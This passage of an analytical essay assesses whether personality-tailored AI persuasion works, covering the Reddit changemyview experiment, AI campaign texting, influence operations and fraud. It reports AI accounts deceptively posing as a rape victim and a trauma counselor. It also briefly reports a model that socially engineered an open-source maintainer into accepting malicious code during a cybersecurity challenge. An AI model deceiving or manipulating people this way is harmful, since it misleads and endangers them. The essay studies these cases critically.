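4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked one in a knockout tournament.
5. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

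The models tailored the personalized replies to demographics and politics, using a profile that contained no personality traits. They wrote the generic replies from the post alone. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on delta-winning comments so that it would write like the community.

The generic replies also varied, because each one responded to the reasons given in the post. The experiment therefore tested what a demographic profile adds to a reply that already addresses the poster's argument.

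### What the draft reported

| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| In the community's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| By human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that personalized AI was the most persuasive. But if the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and personalized replies earned just two more deltas (awards users give to replies that change their view) than generic ones. By a rough calculation, personalization could have made the success rate anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to nearly 10 points better.

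The gap between AI and human users is much larger, but the comparison is uneven. The human figure covers all direct replies, including hurried one-sentence ones, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The AI accounts also made up experiences, whereas honest human users can't claim whatever identity would be most convincing. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026).

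The draft also leaves out posts that later disappeared, so it analyzes only 478 of the 1,061 posts the agents commented on. If users were more likely to delete their posts after certain kinds of reply, the rates could be too high or too low. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, which is lower than any of the AI rates in the table. Part of the difference may be that the agents sometimes commented more than once on the same post.

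### Why people objected, and what the withdrawal means

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and according to the draft, a researcher read every comment to check that it was not harmful or unethical. The users had not consented to the study and could not refuse the profiling, and some had discussed painful subjects with someone who didn't exist. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the moderators rejected novelty as an excuse for the experiment, and that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal action against the university.

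The main fault of both the personalized and the generic replies was that they came from an AI posing as a person. An invented identity, such as that of a trauma counselor, is false evidence. The personalized replies also hid the fact that the recipient had been profiled.

The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash, but their reasons were ethical and don't make the figures wrong. However, the figures come from an interim draft whose authors withheld their names, and outsiders can't check how the team handled the missing posts without a finished paper and its data. The moderators also argued that publication would encourage more experiments without consent, which is a reason to avoid relying on the results even if they are accurate. The results matter little to the question of tailoring, because even at face value they show no clear benefit from using a profile.

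Linch argues that the deception made the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. That is a fair point about the agents, but the recipients were less typical because they had asked strangers on the forum to change their minds.

### Campaigns that text voters

Some American political campaigns used agents openly in 2026. A person usually writes the first text message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers (NPR, *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts worked with the company Convos to support Chris Taylor, a former Democratic legislator. Their agent texted voters identified as undecided and introduced itself as a virtual assistant (Wisconsin Public Radio). It messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three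 weeks (Deseret News, 2026).

Taylor won easily, but it is unknown whether the agent helped, because the reports mention no comparison group of undecided voters who were not contacted. The campaign chose recipients by their political opinions, and the agent tailored its answers to their questions. Nothing in the reports suggests that it estimated anyone's personality.

Another company, Vector Political, told NPR it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is again about 1%. It also said 5–10% of people respond. Both figures could be true if each person received several texts or many responses were too short to count as conversations. Between 10% and 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. All these figures come from the company itself and measure engagement, not changed votes.

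Companies like these also record what voters say they want, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Those messages are tailored to opinions people have volunteered rather than to a guess about their character. Scale to Win, which organizes and raises funds for progressive causes, does not want to use the technology because it thinks the risk of false or offensive messages in a candidate's name outweighs the benefits.

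### Advertising, influence operations and fraud

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several other cases, and AISI lists more. Most of them involve mass production or false identities.

| Use | What the messages were fitted to | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least $187 million of AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections | No individual tailoring described | Campaigns acknowledged that they were not very effective |
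| Five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject | No individual tailoring described | Little or no real audience |
| Hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China | No individual tailoring described | Not measured |
| Influence operations that publish in many languages | The audience's language | Not measured |
| False identities that state-linked actors use to get IT jobs at Western companies | Employers looking for IT workers | Not measured |
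| Recruitment by extremist groups | Not described | Not measured |

The false job applicants show why a fraudster may not need a personality profile, since an employer's advertisement already describes the person it wants to hire. AISI also describes an incident in which a model, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer was worth persuading because of their role in the project.

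These reports contain more evidence of what people sent than of how they chose it. An investigator can see that a set of posts is in French, but would probably need the prompts to learn that someone had written them for anxious readers.

### The argument from scale

Campaigns once had to send everyone the same message or write a few versions for large groups. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI could remove this limit and persuade millions of people directly, without waiting for them to persuade one another. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "hypersuasion" for sending a million people a million different appeals at almost no cost.

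On this view, tailoring can matter even if its effect is small. If it raises the share of people who give by half a percentage point, a million messages bring in 5,000 more donors. With an average gift of €10, that is €50,000, so tailoring would pay for itself if each profile cost less than five cents. An agent could also send different versions, see which ones bring in money and adjust.

The multiplication is correct, but half a percentage point is a very large gain for a message to strangers. In the 2017 beauty campaign on Facebook, that gain would have meant about 15,500 extra purchases, or 40 times the actual total. A relative gain is a safer assumption. If one stranger in a thousand gives and tailoring raises that rate by 23%, as it did in the more successful of the two experiments with cancer charities, a million messages bring in 230 more donors. If each of them gives €10, the extra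 donations would cover the profiling only if each profile cost less than a quarter of a cent.

Testing and adjusting appeals is also slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 23% gain, a charity would need to send each version to about 330,000 strangers. Measuring clicks would give a result sooner, but clicks predict donations poorly. Finding out whether extraverts and introverts respond to different versions would take far more messages. A charity that tests its appeals will therefore usually find a better generic message long before it learns how to tailor one.

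Lower writing costs also help senders of generic messages, who don't need profiles. *Artificial Influence* claims that persuasion works best when it is personal. As support, it cites figures on how many customers are frustrated by impersonal recommendations or say they would buy again from companies that personalize. Those figures describe what customers want from a shop and don't show that personalization makes them easier to persuade.

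Scale is most worrying when a few successes are enough. A fraudster who takes €20,000 from one person in every 10,000 contacted would make a large profit, while a charity that persuades people at the same rate may not cover its costs. The fraudster also doesn't need tailored messages to outperform the best generic message on average, as long as they find those few victims.

### People have to pay attention first

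Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation, and Tadepalli makes a similar argument. Participants in experiments agree to read long, informative messages, whereas a canvasser on the doorstep may have only a few seconds before the door closes. One midterm campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot.

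Persuasion researchers share this concern. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that AI is most persuasive in long, information-dense conversations, which may be the hardest kind to get in real life.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They advertised one on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. At that rate, if a million people saw the advertisement, about 9,000 would write at least two messages. If tailoring the conversation raised the donation rate by half a percentage point, it would add about 45 donors, compared with 5,000 if all million people had the conversation.

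The same team estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each person it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. Simon cites nearly the same range as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how much of an effect survives outside a survey. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect and that advertisements would keep only 1%. They took the 1% from the most pessimistic of 12 experts, while the median expert expected 14%. Applying both figures to both methods gives a very different picture:

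| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement, per person persuaded | Chatbot, per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to end, so the chatbot should keep more of its effect. But even to cost $50 to $75 per person, the chatbot would have to keep at least seven times the share of its effect that the median expert expected advertisements to keep. The advertisements would cost $7 per person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favor the chatbot, and they conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods. They tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A more persuasive model would lower the chatbot's costs, but campaigns would still have to find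 people willing to talk to it.

Campaigns compete with rival messages for limited attention, and their opponents can use the same models. Even a large advantage can disappear once both sides have it.

The difficulty of getting people's attention protects them mainly from agents they have no reason to talk to. A charity's regular donors already open its letters, and many people ask a chatbot questions every day. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favorite. Whoever controls such an assistant already has the user's attention, and may have a long record of the user's conversations to use in tailoring appeals.

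### Are the large effects really missing?

Tadepalli concludes that AI's persuasiveness in experiments has not carried over to the real world. His main evidence comes from the midterm elections, in which Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

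This counts against a huge effect from advertisements made with AI, but it hardly tests agents, because such an advertisement still sends everyone the same message and can't answer questions. An election result also couldn't reveal a modest effect from chatbots. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, 1.7% reply, and the conversations win over 5% of those who reply. The campaign would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would be too small to detect given a polling error of four points.

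The influence operations are also imperfect evidence. None of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI began these reports in 2024, when models were weaker, and the operations investigators catch may be clumsier than the ones they miss.

The Reddit experiment is one case in which agents seemed to have a large effect outside the laboratory, though there are doubts about its figures. It fits Tadepalli's explanation, because everyone who posted there had already agreed to listen. Together with the low reply rates, it suggests that the gap between results in experiments and in real campaigns is mostly due to recipients not paying attention. A personality profile would narrow that gap only if it made people more likely to open or answer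 the first message.

Linch also gives the weak real-world signs more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. The commentary on the *Science* feature reports that the sociologist Robb Willer thinks human persuasion may already be close to its limit after thousands of years of practice. If so, better agents would be only slightly more persuasive, whether or not they had a profile of the recipient.

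### Would anyone notice covert tailoring?

Recipients probably wouldn't notice that a message had been tailored to them. According to the draft, no Reddit user raised a concern during the four-month experiment that AI had written the agents' comments, although some may have had suspicions they didn't post. Tailoring is harder to recognize than AI because each person sees only one version. Ben would have to compare his message with Anna's to discover that the charity had sent her figures and tried to make him feel guilty, and even then he might assume it was testing two letters on randomly chosen people.

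People who run systems that tailor appeals to personality have little reason to disclose it. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients don't want publicity, partly because the clients consider the method a trade secret and partly because they are unsure how the public would react. A charity that doubled its income by profiling donors would have the same reasons to keep quiet. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody tailors appeals to personality. It is somewhat better evidence against dramatic effects in elections, because election results are public.

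Several kinds of records could settle whether it happens:

- An operator's prompts and logs would show whether an agent estimated traits and used them to choose an appeal. A regulator could ask for these.
- AI developers can search their own systems for accounts that request messages for, say, anxious recipients, as long as the operator uses a model that the developer hosts.
- In fraud cases, victims' messages and bank records would show what the fraudster wrote and how much each person lost. Investigators would also need messages to people who didn't pay, since the successes alone can't show what worked.

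None of these would show that tailoring raises more money. A charity could test this by randomly sending its regular donors a generic appeal, an appeal fitted to their own personality profile, or one fitted to somebody else's. If 5% normally give, detecting an increase to 5.5% would take about 31,000 people in each group, which is feasible for a large charity. The charity should follow them for at least a year and count canceled donations and complaints, because an appeal that raises more at first could drive donors away later.

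Such a trial could avoid the main fault of the Reddit experiment. The charity could ask donors to fill in the questionnaire, tell them that it will use their answers to test different appeals, and let them refuse. It would not have to reveal which appeal each donor will get. Donors who agree may be more trusting than the rest, and they would know about the profiling, so the trial would provide weaker evidence about covert tailoring.
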